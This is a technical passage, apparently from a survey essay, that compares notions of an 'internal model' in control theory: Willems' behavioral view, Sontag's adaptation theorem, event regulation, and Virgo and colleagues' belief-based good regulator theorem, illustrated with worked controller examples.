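Willems describes a model as an "exclusion law" because it allows some signals and rules out the rest. Ohm's law, for example, allows the pairs of voltage V and current I with V = RI and excludes all others. It does not make either one the cause of the other. Willems objects to starting from inputs and outputs because physics often does not determine which variable is the input. Heat supplied to a metal bar raises its temperature, but a hot bar also radiates heat, so either quantity can drive the other.

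For the four-state signal, the exosystem's behavior is the set E of all sequences with d'' + d = 0, where d'' is again the value two steps later. E contains the repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, 0 and every other sequence in which each value is the negative of the value two steps earlier, such as the repeating sequence 3, 5, −3, −5.

States have no special role here. Willems treats them as latent variables, auxiliary quantities that help an engineer write a model down but are not what the model is about. For linear equations with constant coefficients, one can always eliminate them. Controller A outputs u = x1, so u'' = −x2' = −x1 − e, which leaves

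u'' + u = −e.

For controller B, which measures the disturbance, the same step gives u'' = −d. The version of A that stores x1 and x1 + x2 gives the same equation as A. An idle counter made Wonham's set-theoretic theorem inapplicable, but it causes no difficulty in a theory without states, because it never affects u or e and so does not appear in the equation.

In this approach, control means adding laws that signals must satisfy. The connected system allows only the signals that both the plant and the controller allow. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, used a physical example to argue that the familiar input-output feedback loop is less universal than engineers are taught. Taken literally, defining control as adding laws would let a controller succeed by imposing the law d = 0, which rules out disturbances. A definition of regulation must therefore require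 the controller to leave outside signals unrestricted.

### The principle as an inclusion

Fiaz, Takaba and Trentelman include this requirement in their behavioral treatment of regulation, *The Internal Model Principle* (2010), and return to the subject in *Tracking and regulation in the behavioral framework* (2011). They work with linear differential equations, but their version of the principle carries over to discrete time.

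Consider a loop that allows certain pairs (e, d) of an error and an outside signal, with d free. Let N be the set of signals d that the loop allows together with an error of exactly zero at all times. Suppose also that no signal in E fades away, apart from the zero signal. (Fiaz and colleagues show that the fading part of an exosystem makes no difference to whether a controller regulates.) Then the error tends to zero for every signal in E exactly when two conditions hold:

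- with d = 0, every error that the loop allows tends to zero;
- E ⊆ N, so the loop allows every signal in E at zero error.

Fiaz and colleagues call the second condition a version of the internal model principle.

The two conditions are sufficient because the laws are linear. If the loop allows (e, d) and also (0, d), it allows their difference (e, 0), and by the first condition e tends to zero. The conditions are also necessary. The first follows because the zero signal belongs to E. For the inclusion, we write the loop's law with all the error terms on the left and all the disturbance terms on the right. If e tends to zero, so does the left side, and therefore the right side. The right side combines shifted copies of d, so like d it contains only modes that do not fade, and it can tend to zero only if it is zero throughout. The law therefore holds with e = 0, so d belongs to N.

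To apply this test to controllers A and B, we eliminate u by means of the plant equation e = d − gu.

| Loop | Law for e and d | Signals allowed at zero error | Includes E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, any nonzero gain g | e'' + (1 − g)e = d'' + d | d'' + d = 0 | Yes |
| B, gain 1 | e'' = d'' + d | d'' + d = 0 | Yes |
| B, gain 1.2 | e'' = d'' + 1.2d | d'' + 1.2d = 0 | No |

The first condition always holds for B, and for A it requires g to be between 0 and 2. At a gain of 1, the two loops have identical laws, so no definition based on their trajectories can distinguish them.

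The inclusion also does not show which part of the loop contains the model. In Fiaz and colleagues' version of the principle, "the controller or the plant" must contain the exosystem's dynamics. The plant that accumulates its input and the controller without memory together follow a constant target r, and their loop's law is e' − 0.5e = r' − r. Setting e = 0 leaves r' = r, so the loop allows all constant targets at zero error, even though the controller stores nothing.

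The loop may also allow more signals than the exosystem produces. A controller that cancels constants as well as period-four signals still satisfies the inclusion for E. In the extreme case, the disturbance never reaches the error, so the loop allows every d at zero error and N contains all signals. If the inclusion were the only requirement, this loop would model every possible exosystem. The definition of Baltieri and colleagues, by contrast, allows a model to hold less detail than its referent.

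Fiaz and colleagues handle this case by removing some signals before looking for a regulator. They remove any outside signal that the plant allows while both the error and the controller's variables stay at zero, since the controller cannot detect such a signal and it causes no error. They prove that a controller regulates against the full exosystem exactly when it regulates against what remains. This step removes disturbances that never reach the plant. It also removes the constant targets of the accumulating plant, because that plant can hold any constant value without input from the controller. The controller then only has to stabilise the loop.

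For the remaining signals, their main theorem does constrain the controller. It says that a regulator exists only if every outside signal has a matching control signal that holds the error at zero. The proof shows that any regulator's law must allow such control signals. In the example, the required output is u = d/g. Controller A's law, u'' + u = −e, allows this output with e = 0 at every gain. Controller B's law, u'' = −d, allows it only at g = 1, because otherwise u'' would have to equal both −d/g and −d.

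But B's law at g = 1 passes this test only while B receives the disturbance as input, since B comes to rest without it. A definition has to specify what a component receives in order to distinguish one that generates the signal from one that relays it.

### Adaptation without a controller

Sontag includes this in his definition, where the model is a subsystem that receives only the regulated output and can generate every outside signal while that output is zero. His 2003 theorem does not assume that the system is already divided into a plant and a controller, because living cells do not come with such a division. It also does not assume robustness.

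The system has a state x, an outside signal d and an output e, with

dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)d and e = h(x).

The system *adapts* to a class of signals if, for every signal in the class and every starting state, x stays bounded and e tends to zero. An exosystem generates the class, and each trajectory of the exosystem must keep returning arbitrarily close to its starting point, as constant and periodic signals do.

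Sontag's signal-detection condition excludes systems that adapt only because d has no effect on their output. It requires a number r, the relative degree, such that the output and its first r − 1 derivatives do not depend on the present value of d, while the r-th derivative has the form a(x) + b(x)d with b(x) never zero. A jump in d then always causes a jump in the r-th derivative. In the cruise-control example, r is 1 because a sudden change of slope immediately changes the car's acceleration. For linear systems, the condition requires only that d have some effect on the output.

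Under these assumptions and two technical ones, a change of coordinates splits the state into parts z1 and z2. The second part obeys

dz2/dt = f2(e, z2),

so neither d nor z1 affects it except through e. Moreover, there is a readout φ such that for each signal d in the class, some solution of dz2/dt = f2(0, z2) satisfies φ(z2(t)) = d(t) at all times.

In the first step of the proof, Sontag finds a trajectory on which the output is exactly zero. He picks later and later moments at which the exosystem has almost returned to its starting state. Because x stays bounded, the system's states at some of these moments approach a limit, and the output is zero forever on the trajectory starting from that limit. The second step uses signal detection. If the output is always zero, its r-th derivative is also zero, which gives a(x) + b(x)d = 0 and therefore d = −a/b. In the new coordinates, z1 consists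 of the output and its first r − 1 derivatives, which are all zero here, so −a/b depends only on z2 and gives the readout.

For the car, z2 is the integrator's stored error z, with dz/dt = e. The acceleration vanishes at zero error only if θ = 1.32·ki·z/9.8, and this equation is the readout. Anyone who knows the car's constants can use it to compute the slope of the road from z, although nothing in the controller calculates the slope.

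Because the split is made after the fact, the same reasoning implies that controller B contains a model at a gain of 1. B computes x2' = d, but in that loop d = x1 + e, so we can also write x2' = x1 + e. In this form the error alone drives the two stored numbers, and at zero error they generate every signal in E. (Sontag's theorem concerns continuous time and requires a lag between signal and output, which this loop lacks.) Here "contains" means that the whole system's equations can be written in this form, whether or not any part is wired that way.

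Generating the signals is a weaker requirement than copying the exosystem. For linear systems, Sontag shows that the subsystem must also contain a copy of the exosystem if different exosystem states always produce different signals. In suitable coordinates, the exosystem's matrix is then a block of the subsystem's matrix. Two identical oscillators whose outputs are added do not meet this condition, and a single oscillator can generate all their signals. Sontag expects a full nonlinear version to involve quotients of systems.

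### A bacterium's integrator

Sontag had biology in mind. *E. coli* bacteria steer by the concentrations of nearby chemicals. When a concentration jumps to a new constant level, the activity of the enzymes that control the cell's motors changes briefly and then returns to its usual value. Signal detection is a natural assumption here because a cell often needs to register a change before it settles down again, whereas an engineer would prefer a car's passengers not to notice a change of slope.

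Francis and Wonham's robustness assumption suits this case less well. As Sontag points out, it would require the cell to keep adapting perfectly even if arbitrary direct connections were added between the outside chemical and the motor signals, which experimenters could hardly check.

His example is a published model of the cell's receptors. Let x1 be the concentration of free receptors, x2 that of receptors bound to the chemical, and L the concentration of the chemical outside. With positive constants a1 to a6,

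dx1/dt = a1 − a2x1 + a3x2 − a4x1L,

dx2/dt = a5 − a6x2 + a4x1L.

The activity is a2x1 + (a6 − a3)x2, up to a constant factor, and the output y is a1 + a5 minus this activity. Adding the two equations cancels the terms with L and gives d(x1 + x2)/dt = y. The total receptor concentration therefore integrates the output, although neither equation alone has the form of an integrator.

Suppose that a3 = 0, a6 = 2 and the other constants are 1. Without the chemical, x1 settles at 1 and x2 at 0.5. At L = 1, they settle at 0.5 and 0.75. The activity x1 + 2x2 is 2 in both cases, but the total x1 + x2 falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The total therefore carries information about the outside concentration that the activity does not.

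If a6 is 1 instead of 2, detection fails. The activity then equals the total, and the output obeys dy/dt = −y regardless of L. The system adapts perfectly to every signal because the output never responds to any. The total still integrates the output, but it returns to 2 at every concentration, so it holds no information about the chemical. Sontag treats such a coincidence of constants as accidental, but this case shows how much of the conclusion depends on the detection condition.

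Sontag admits that the theorem has no use once a biologist has equations like these, because the biologist can find the integrator directly. He suggests using the principle earlier, to choose among candidate mechanisms for a cell that is known to adapt. He also mentions circadian clocks as possible internal models of day and night. He calls his technical assumptions quite strong for nonlinear systems, and weaker ones yield only a local result or a subsystem that also receives derivatives of the output.

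Real cells may also adapt only approximately. *An approximate internal model principle* (Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, 2008) extends the result to nonlinear systems that detect signals and bring the output close to zero. Such systems need only an approximate model of the signal.

### Regulating events

Exact regulation needs an exact generator, and an approximate generator normally leaves some error. Sepulchre and colleagues argue that many tasks need only the timing of certain events to match, not the whole trajectory. Many trajectories can produce the same events. For example, fireflies can flash in unison while flying separately, and metronomes can tick in unison although their arms move differently.

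One motivating example for Sepulchre and colleagues is a 1995 experiment in which Mainen and Sejnowski stimulated the same neuron 25 times with each of two currents. Under a constant current, the first few spikes came at the same times in every trial, but the later ones drifted apart. Under a fluctuating current, repeated identically each time, the spike times varied little between trials. Sepulchre and colleagues' explanation is that a constant current turns the neuron into a self-sustaining oscillator, and nothing corrects a small shift in its phase. With brief, well-separated triggers, the neuron returns towards rest between spikes, so earlier differences fade and the next trigger sets the timing again.

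They then simulate a neuron that receives unwanted current from another neuron through a synapse. The controller injects an opposing current, which it calculates by feeding the other neuron's measured voltage into its own model of the synapse. Like controller B, it relays a measurement, and it cancels the disturbance exactly only if its constants match those of the real synapse. But to prevent unwanted spikes, it only needs enough inhibition to keep the voltage below the firing threshold. In the simulations it did so for a range of errors in the modelled synapse's strength, speed and reversal voltage, although the voltage no longer followed the undisturbed trajectory.

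The four-state signal shows roughly how much this relaxes the requirement. Suppose d swings between 1 and −1, an error of size 0.5 or more triggers an alarm, and the only task is to prevent alarms once the loop has settled. Controller B's settled error is (1 − g)d, so any gain between 0.5 and 1.5 works, whereas exact regulation requires g = 1. Based on the errors already calculated, controller A with a gain of 1 prevents alarms for a sine wave with a period of 4.1 steps, but not for one with a period of 5.

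This example still only requires the error to stay within a tolerance, which control theorists already call practical regulation. Making the error smaller requires either a better model or stronger feedback. Sepulchre and colleagues hope to avoid that trade-off by using synapses for feedback. Ordinary error feedback acts strongly whenever the error is large, whereas a synapse acts strongly only when the voltages of both neurons are in a particular range, which can lie around the firing threshold. The correction is then strong during events and weak at other times, when the trajectories are free to differ.

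In their most developed example, a circuit of four artificial neurons drives a pendulum through two motors. A feedback signal advances or delays the circuit's bursts whenever the pendulum crosses certain angles. Changing the connections between the neurons from inhibitory to excitatory switches the pendulum from small swings to large ones. The circuit's voltages have no direct relationship to the pendulum's angle, yet Sepulchre and colleagues call the circuit an internal model because it reproduces the required sequence of events. The circuit still needs some calibration, so the full design includes an adaptive controller that tunes the two parameters that set the duration and frequency of the bursts.

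This use of "internal model" does not fit the trajectory-based definitions. The inclusion E ⊆ N requires exact trajectories, and Sontag's subsystem must generate the outside signal while its input is zero. A neuron that fires only when triggered stays at rest without input, so by Sontag's test it can generate only a constant. A definition for events would have to compare both sequences of events, much as supervisory control does, and their timing, which supervisory control usually leaves out. The examples of Sepulchre and colleagues show that a loosely calibrated generator can be enough for event regulation, but not that a regulator must contain one.

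## When can a controller be read as holding beliefs?

Someone who knows how a controller works can often infer something about the outside world from its state. For instance, a driver who knows the car's constants can work out the slope of the road from the integrator's stored error. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) bases a definition on this kind of inference. An observer assigns a belief about the outside world to each state of a system. The assignment is valid only if the beliefs change, as the system runs, as the observer's chosen model of the world requires.

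### Consistent beliefs

One of their examples is a machine with three states and two possible inputs. Suppose a bag holds either only red balls or only green ones. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and the machine receives the colour of each ball drawn. An observer reads the three states as "unsure", "certainly red" and "certainly green", where "unsure" gives each colour a probability of one half. A red ball takes the machine from "unsure" to "certainly red", and further red balls leave it there. This reading is consistent because Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the same changes in belief for a person who knows that the bag holds a single colour.

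In general, the observer makes two choices. The *interpretation map* ψ gives the probability ψ(h | x) of each hidden outside state h when the machine is in state x. The *model* κ gives the probability κ(h', s | h) that the outside state changes from h to h' and produces the input s. Together they give the probability of the next outside state and the input,

J(h', s | x) = Σ ψ(h | x) κ(h', s | h), summed over all h.

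Summing J over all h' gives P(s | x), the probability of the input alone. The reading is consistent if, whenever the input s can take the machine from x to x', every h' satisfies

J(h', s | x) = P(s | x) · ψ(h' | x').

If P(s | x) is not zero, we can divide by it. The equation then requires the belief assigned to the new state to be the old belief, carried one step forward and updated on s. Statisticians call this way of tracking a changing hidden state *Bayesian filtering*.

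If P(s | x) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero, so it doesn't constrain the machine's response. Virgo and colleagues call such an input *subjectively impossible*. A green ball is subjectively impossible when the machine is in the state "certainly red", so the machine may respond to it in any way, even at random.

Another of their examples is the discrete integrator with its inputs restricted to +1 and −1. It stores a whole number k and adds each input to it. The observer can read it as working out which of two coins produces the inputs, one that gives +1 three quarters of the time or one that does so a quarter of the time. Each +1 triples the odds in favour of the first coin and each −1 divides them by three, so the odds are 3^k to 1. If the observer instead assumes coins that give +1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9^k to 1. At k = 2, the probability of the first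 coin is 90 per cent under the first reading and about 99 per cent under the second. Both readings are consistent, and nothing in the integrator favours either.

A machine that counts the two inputs separately has a richer reading, in which it estimates a coin's bias as any value between 0 and 1. The two-coin readings also apply to it, because k is the difference between its counts.

The consistency equation does not involve the actual outside world, so beliefs can be consistent and wrong. For example, the two-coin readings would remain consistent even if the integrator's inputs strictly alternated between +1 and −1, which a coin would be very unlikely to do. An experimenter could in principle test whether a proposed reading is consistent by measuring how the machine changes state. To choose between several consistent readings, she would need further evidence, such as what the machine's designer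 intended.

Consistency is still a demanding requirement. For machines with finitely many states, it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If every input could take the machine from any state to any other, a consistent reading would have to assign the same belief to every state. Even a little noise of this kind rules out every informative reading, because the definition allows only exact updating.

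### A homomorphic image turned round

A belief can also be a set of possible states without probabilities. Updating such a *possibilistic* belief means discarding the states that an observation rules out and advancing the rest by one time step. Baltieri and colleagues use possibilistic beliefs to connect interpretation maps with their definition of a model as a homomorphic image.

An observer can use their map μ in reverse. If the model is in state m, the modelled system must be in one of the states that μ sends to m, which make up the fibre of m. For the one-bit controller that matches |d|, p = 1 stands for the belief that the outside state is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and p = 0 for the belief that it is (0, 1) or (0, −1). Because μ respects the dynamics, every state in the fibre of m moves to a state in the fibre of the model's next state.

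These successors need not fill that fibre. For example, if the discrete integrator is subject to a constant disturbance d and the model records only d, the fibre of d = 1 contains the joint states (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the second number is the integrator's z. All three states become (1, 1) after one step, so a person who knew the true update rule could conclude that z = 1. The reading based on fibres still allows all three values of z, because the fibre of d = 1 still contains all three states.

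Baltieri and colleagues therefore choose an approximate model of the outside dynamics, which replaces each state's successor with the whole fibre of μ that contains it. They prove that, with this choice, every homomorphic image of an autonomous system has a Bayesian filtering interpretation. If μ merges no states, the approximation is exact and each belief contains a single state.

Under the assumptions of Baltieri and colleagues' internal model theorems, the same controller can be read as holding beliefs about the whole loop and, in a separate reading, about the exosystem, which then serves as the model κ. They connect this with Wonham's description of the exosystem as a convenient fiction, since it only has to satisfy the consistency equation and need not be a physical system.

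This is a very limited form of filtering, however, because it ignores the observations. An image of an autonomous system is also autonomous, so it cannot respond to what it receives. In the construction, the observation is the complete present state of the modelled system, but learning which state in a fibre is the actual one does not improve the forecast, because all of them lead to the same set under the approximate dynamics.

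The belief sets also never overlap, because μ sends each outside state to exactly one model state. This excludes ordinary learning. In the bag example, "unsure" allows both colours and "certainly red" allows only red, so these beliefs overlap and no homomorphic image could produce them. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that Bayesian filtering interpretations are the more general notion of model.

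### A theorem about all good regulators

A reasoner in this sense need not act or have goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds actions and goals to the interpretation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Biehl and Virgo call a machine paired with a POMDP an agent if the machine has a consistent interpretation and its outputs are optimal given the beliefs that interpretation assigns to it. The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and need not exist physically.

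In their 2025 good regulator theorem, Virgo and colleagues replace the probabilities with sets of possible states and the rewards with a set of acceptable states. At each step, a controller in state x takes the action out(x). The environment, which here includes everything outside the controller, moves from y to y' and produces a sensor reading s, according to

(y', s) = env(y, out(x)).

The controller then moves to next(x, s).

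The *good set* G is another name for the target set, which contains the joint states (x, y) in which the goal is met. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty invariant set inside G. The controller is a *good regulator* if a regulating set exists, because a loop that starts in R stays in G forever.

This definition requires much less than Wonham's assumptions do. The loop does not have to reach R from other starting states, and the controller does not have to run by itself once the loop is in R. The goal can also concern the controller's own state. For example, if an animal keeps its body temperature within safe limits, G restricts the animal's state, but under the theorem the animal still has a model of its surroundings.

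To define that model, suppose a person knows only that the environment's state lies in a set B. She takes the action a and reads s from the sensor. She can then conclude that the new state lies in the set

update(B, a, s) = {y' : env(y, a) = (y', s) for some y in B}.

Virgo and colleagues also allow her to forget, which means adopting any larger set that includes this one. A map ψ from controller states to sets of environment states is a *consistent belief map* if

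update(ψ(x), out(x), s) ⊆ ψ(next(x, s))

for every x and s. If s is subjectively impossible, the left side is empty and the condition holds automatically.

The *normative map* φ defines the goal by assigning to each controller state x the set of environment states that are acceptable while the controller is in x. The controller is a *subjective good regulator* if ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x and at least one ψ(x) is non-empty. In other words, the beliefs attributed to the controller always imply that its goal is met.

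The theorem states that a controller is a good regulator with the sets G and R exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with the true environment as its model and

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R} and φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}.

The proof matches the two definitions part by part. R is invariant exactly when each y in ψ(x) leads to a y' in ψ(next(x, s)), where s is the reading that y produces. For a given s, these states y' make up update(ψ(x), out(x), s), so this is the consistency condition for a belief map. R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty, and R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x.

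The proof is short because ψ is only another way of writing R, with the joint states grouped by controller state. The theorem shows that staying in a set of joint states and updating beliefs consistently are the same condition, so it adds nothing new about how the loop behaves.

### Reading controller B

The beliefs depend on the choice of set, as controller B shows. B measures the disturbance d and updates by x1' = −x2 and x2' = d. At a gain of 1, its only regulating set R is its attractor, the four joint states with x = w, so the theorem assigns each state x in R the belief that w equals x. Each of these beliefs contains a single outside state, so the measurement never adds information. The theorem assigns the empty set, which Virgo and colleagues call an absurd belief, to the five controller states that do not occur in R, but the loop never enters those states when it starts in R.

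A weaker reading, "w2 equals x2", makes the measurement informative. It is consistent because w2 and x2 both take the value of d at the next step. The table shows one update under this reading, starting from each value of x2.

| x2 | Possible outside states | Measured d | States left | Next outside state | New x2 | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
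| 0 | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 | (0, −1) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0), (−1, 0) |
| −1 | (0, −1) | 0 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0), (−1, 0) |

When x2 = 0, two outside states are possible, and measuring d = 1 leaves only (1, 0). In the last two rows, the new belief allows two states, although a person following the signal would know exactly which one comes next. If B started with x = w, x1 still stores the missing sign, so the sign is lost in the observer's reading, not in the controller.

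This weaker reading does not make B a subjective good regulator. When x = (1, 0), it allows both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the error is zero only for (1, 0). The observer must also use x1 to explain why B's output is right.

A smaller controller, which cancels d by measuring w2 and storing z' = −w2, has a model in the new sense but not in Wonham's. Its regulating set consists of the four joint states with z = w1, so by the theorem its state means "w1 equals z". Its observations matter because z doesn't always determine w2. When z = 0, the outside state may be (0, 1) or (0, −1), and measuring w2 shows which.

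The theorem also applies to regulation within a tolerance, where Wonham's feedback condition fails. Suppose an integrator has to stay within 1 of a disturbance d that moves by at most 1 at each step. An observer can read the integrator's state z as the belief that d is within 1 of z. At z = 5, d may be 4, 5 or 6. An error of 1 shows that d is 6, so the next value may be 5, 6 or 7. The integrator moves to z = 6, which the observer reads as exactly those values. These beliefs overlap and depend on the observations, unlike those obtained from a homomorphic image. As in Wonham's setting, the environment's state has to determine all future movements of d, but the controller's beliefs don't have to.

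### One controller, many models

The model attributed to a controller need not be a model of the true environment. Virgo and colleagues point out that if a controller would regulate in some imagined environment, an observer can interpret it as having a model of that environment.

Controller A, which receives only the error, can be interpreted as having a model of a plant with any gain. Suppose the observer assumes a plant gain of g and reads A's state x as certainty that the outside state is gx. According to this model, the error is zero and the outside state makes a quarter turn. When the error is zero, A's state also makes a quarter turn, so its new state stands for the correct new outside state. The reading is therefore consistent for every g.

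A nonzero error is subjectively impossible in all these readings, so the readings place no condition on how A responds to errors. But A relies on that response to recover after the gain changes. At a gain of 3, A's loop is unstable and any small error grows. A still counts as a good regulator by the 2025 definition, because it keeps the error at zero if it starts in exactly the right state. The definition covers many systems partly because it does not require the robustness that engineers want from feedback.

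### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how permissive their theorem is. The doorstop has one state, one possible action and one possible sensor reading, and its goal is to hold a door open. The environment and the regulating set R can be arbitrarily complicated. According to the theorem, an observer can interpret the doorstop as believing that the environment is in R. If that is true now, it will also be true at the next step, so the belief never has to change.

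They call this interpretation trivial because the belief does not vary with the doorstop's state, and they do not think it should necessarily be taken seriously. The controller that always outputs 1 to match w1² + w2² can be interpreted only in the same trivial way.

At the other extreme is a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. The sets of possibilities attributed to her reflect what she knows and shrink as she learns more. Virgo and colleagues explain the difference by how closely a system is "intertwined" with its environment. Many of the simple agents studied in artificial life fall between the two extremes, since they respond to their environment but also rely on its dynamics for part of what they achieve. Virgo and colleagues give no measure of intertwinedness, so the theorem alone does not show where a particular controller belongs on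 this scale.

They also use the doorstop to answer Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that designing a regulator has to begin with building a model. That conclusion does not follow if the model can be the kind a doorstop has. Thobani raises a similar objection.

Philosophers who hold that a system has beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them face a similar problem. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of this view might imply that thermometers have beliefs. Daniel Dennett avoids this by requiring that attributing beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The doorstop would presumably fail this test, since its shape and weight already explain why the door stays open. Biehl and Virgo are inspired by Dennett but replace his comparison of explanations with a consistency check, which the doorstop passes.

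### What the observer decides

Virgo and colleagues hold that whether a controller has a model depends partly on an observer, who has to decide where the controller ends and its environment begins, what goal to attribute to it, and how to interpret it as achieving that goal. The good set may come from a robot designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about an organism's evolution, but it is not a physical fact about the loop.

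Once the observer has made these choices, the dynamics alone determine whether the interpretation is consistent. For example, nobody can read B's state as "w2 equals −x2", because a measurement of 1 makes both w2 and x2 equal to 1. Virgo and colleagues therefore regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as a real property of the system, even though the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the controller. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes a related approach that interprets a system's outward behaviour without referring to its internal state.

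Virgo and colleagues borrow Seth and Tsakiris's distinction between *being* a model and *having* one. A homomorphic image of a system is a model because it behaves like a simplified version of that system. A system has a model if its states encode beliefs about something else. Virgo and colleagues describe their own notion as a kind of having a model, and they interpret Baltieri and colleagues' result as showing that being a model implies having one. But they concede that, because the observer supplies the beliefs, one could argue that their controllers only *are* models in Seth and Tsakiris's terms.

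They also consider removing the observer, either by studying every possible boundary, goal and interpretation together or by scoring them numerically. A biological alternative would treat an organism's survival as its basic goal, so the good set would contain every state in which the organism still exists. This might single out a goal for a bacterium, but someone would still need to specify what counts as success for a cruise control.

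## Which notion of model implies which?

One notion of model implies another if every controller that has a model in the first sense also has one in the second. Virgo and colleagues describe one such implication when they say that being a model implies having one. The other notions can be ordered in the same way, although some pairs are independent and others cannot be compared.

### From exact copies to beliefs

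Every isomorphic copy is a homomorphic image in which no states have merged, but some homomorphic images do merge states. For example, the bit in the one-bit controller that matches |d| is an image of the four-state signal, but it can't be an isomorphic copy because it has only two states.

A notion from the nonlinear theory lies between the two. Bin and colleagues call an exosystem *immersed* in another system if a map τ carries its states into that system, respects the dynamics and preserves the control signal that regulation requires. In discrete time, if F is the other system's update and r reads an output from its state, the conditions are

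τ(f(w)) = F(τ(w)) and u(w) = r(τ(w)),

where f is the exosystem's update and u(w) the required control. An exact copy always meets them, because its state determines w and therefore u(w). An immersion always contains a homomorphic image, which consists of the states that τ reaches. The one-bit controller is an immersion but not a copy. If the task is to match d itself, a bit that flips in time with the signal is still an image but no longer an immersion, since no readout of two alternating states gives 1, 0, −1, 0.

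The difference between a copy and an image disappears if the analyst may first merge states of the exosystem, as Wonham's observable factor does. The Alignment Forum post *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* summarises Wonham's theorem as saying that the controller and its environment are isomorphic at some level of coarse-graining. Calling them isomorphic is therefore a strong claim only if the analyst fixes the exosystem's states before looking at the controller.

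A model of the exosystem is also a model of the whole loop. Every joint state of the loop includes exactly one exosystem state, so the exosystem is an image of the loop, and any image of the exosystem is therefore an image of the loop too. The converse is false, because controller A with an idle counter from 0 to 2 is an image of the loop but has too many states to be an image of the exosystem.

Every image of an autonomous system can be interpreted as holding beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues proved this using an approximate version of the outside dynamics. Virgo and colleagues' definition makes the approximation unnecessary because it allows a reasoner to forget, so the reasoner can take the whole next fibre as its belief.

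### A thermostat with a tolerance band

The implication from images to beliefs does not hold in reverse, because some controllers have to keep reacting to what they observe. Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. Suppose the temperature changes in whole degrees. In mild weather, each step raises it by 2 degrees if the heater is on and lowers it by 1 if the heater is off. In cold weather, it rises by 1 or falls by 2 instead, and the weather can change at any step. The thermostat reads each new temperature, switches the heater off at 24 or above and on at 20 or below, and otherwise leaves the heater as it is.

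An observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 23 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 25 °C. If the heater is on, the next temperature is between 20 and 25 °C. The heater stays on if the reading is 23 or less and switches off if it is 24 or 25, so either way the actual temperature lies in the range for the new state. The same is true if the heater starts off. Both ranges lie within the band, so the thermostat is a good regulator with consistent beliefs.

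The thermostat is not a homomorphic image of the loop, because its state alone does not determine its next state. The state "on" is always followed by "on" at 19 °C and by "off" at 23 °C. The thermostat's beliefs also overlap between 21 and 23 °C, which the fibres of a homomorphism cannot do.

No controller that runs by itself could do this job. Suppose such a controller ran the heaters in two identical rooms, one in constantly mild weather and the other in constantly cold weather. Whether the heaters are on or off, the gap between the rooms' temperatures grows by one degree at every step, so after seven steps the two temperatures cannot both lie in a band six degrees wide.

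### Modes and copies

A controller can replicate the exosystem's modes without containing an isomorphic copy of it, and vice versa. At a gain of 1, controller B, which measures the disturbance, contains an exact copy of the exosystem by Wonham's definition, but both eigenvalues of its matrix are 0, so it does not replicate the exosystem's modes. Two cases of repeated oscillators show that controllers driven only by the error can also have one property without the other.

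If the exosystem consists of two identical oscillators that together produce one disturbance, controller A has all the required modes but follows only the oscillators' sum. It is therefore not an exact copy of the exosystem.

When one oscillator disturbs two outputs, a single controller A connected to both outputs regulates them perfectly as long as both gains are 1. This controller contains an exact copy of the exosystem but only half of the modes that robust regulation requires.

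For a linear controller in a stable, perfectly regulating loop, having the exosystem's modes is equivalent to holding an exact copy of the exosystem if the controller receives only the error, there is one output, and the exosystem's state can eventually be determined from the disturbance. If the controller has the modes, its output has to match a signal that differs for every exosystem state, so its own states must differ too, and it holds an exact copy. Conversely, if it holds an exact copy, the equation ΓS = CΓ implies that the exosystem's matrix is a block of the controller's matrix in suitable coordinates, so the controller has the modes.

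The exosystem with two identical oscillators is exceptional among linear exosystems. *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (2024) builds its internal model from the minimal polynomial and notes that it generically equals the characteristic polynomial, whose degree is the number of values the exosystem stores. For two identical oscillators, the minimal polynomial has degree 2 and the characteristic polynomial has degree 4. If the period of one oscillator changes slightly, both degrees are 4, and A can no longer cancel the disturbance. The case with two outputs is not exceptional, because it depends on the number of errors rather than on matching frequencies.

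### Where trajectories fit

In the trajectory-based version, a loop contains a model if it allows every exosystem signal at zero error. A linear loop does this exactly when the exosystem's polynomial divides the polynomial acting on the disturbance. In controller B's loop, the polynomial acting on the disturbance is λ² + g, where g is the plant's gain. The exosystem's polynomial is λ² + 1, which divides λ² + g only when g = 1.

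For linear systems, Sontag connects this condition with modes by showing that any factor of the polynomial acting on the disturbance can be rewritten as part of a feedback component that receives only the error. If regulation is perfect, an equivalent description of the loop therefore contains the modes, though the installed controller may lack them, as controller B does.

By Paunonen and Pohjolainen's copy rule, the controller of a stable loop contains replicated modes if and only if the inclusion is robust, meaning that it still holds after any small change in the plant.

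For systems described by states, *simulation relations* show that the homomorphism notion of a model implies the trajectory notion. A simulation relation from one system to another pairs states of the first with states of the second so that every starting state of the first has a partner, paired states give the same output, and the second system can match every step of the first with a step that leads to paired states again. *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) restates the known result that such a relation implies that the first system's behaviours are included in the second's, and that a bisimulation implies that the two sets of behaviours are equal. *Simulation and Bisimulation over Multiple Time Scales in a Behavioral Setting* (2014) proves the corresponding result for systems defined by their signals, but notes that the result does not extend to the paper's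 asynchronous kind of simulation.

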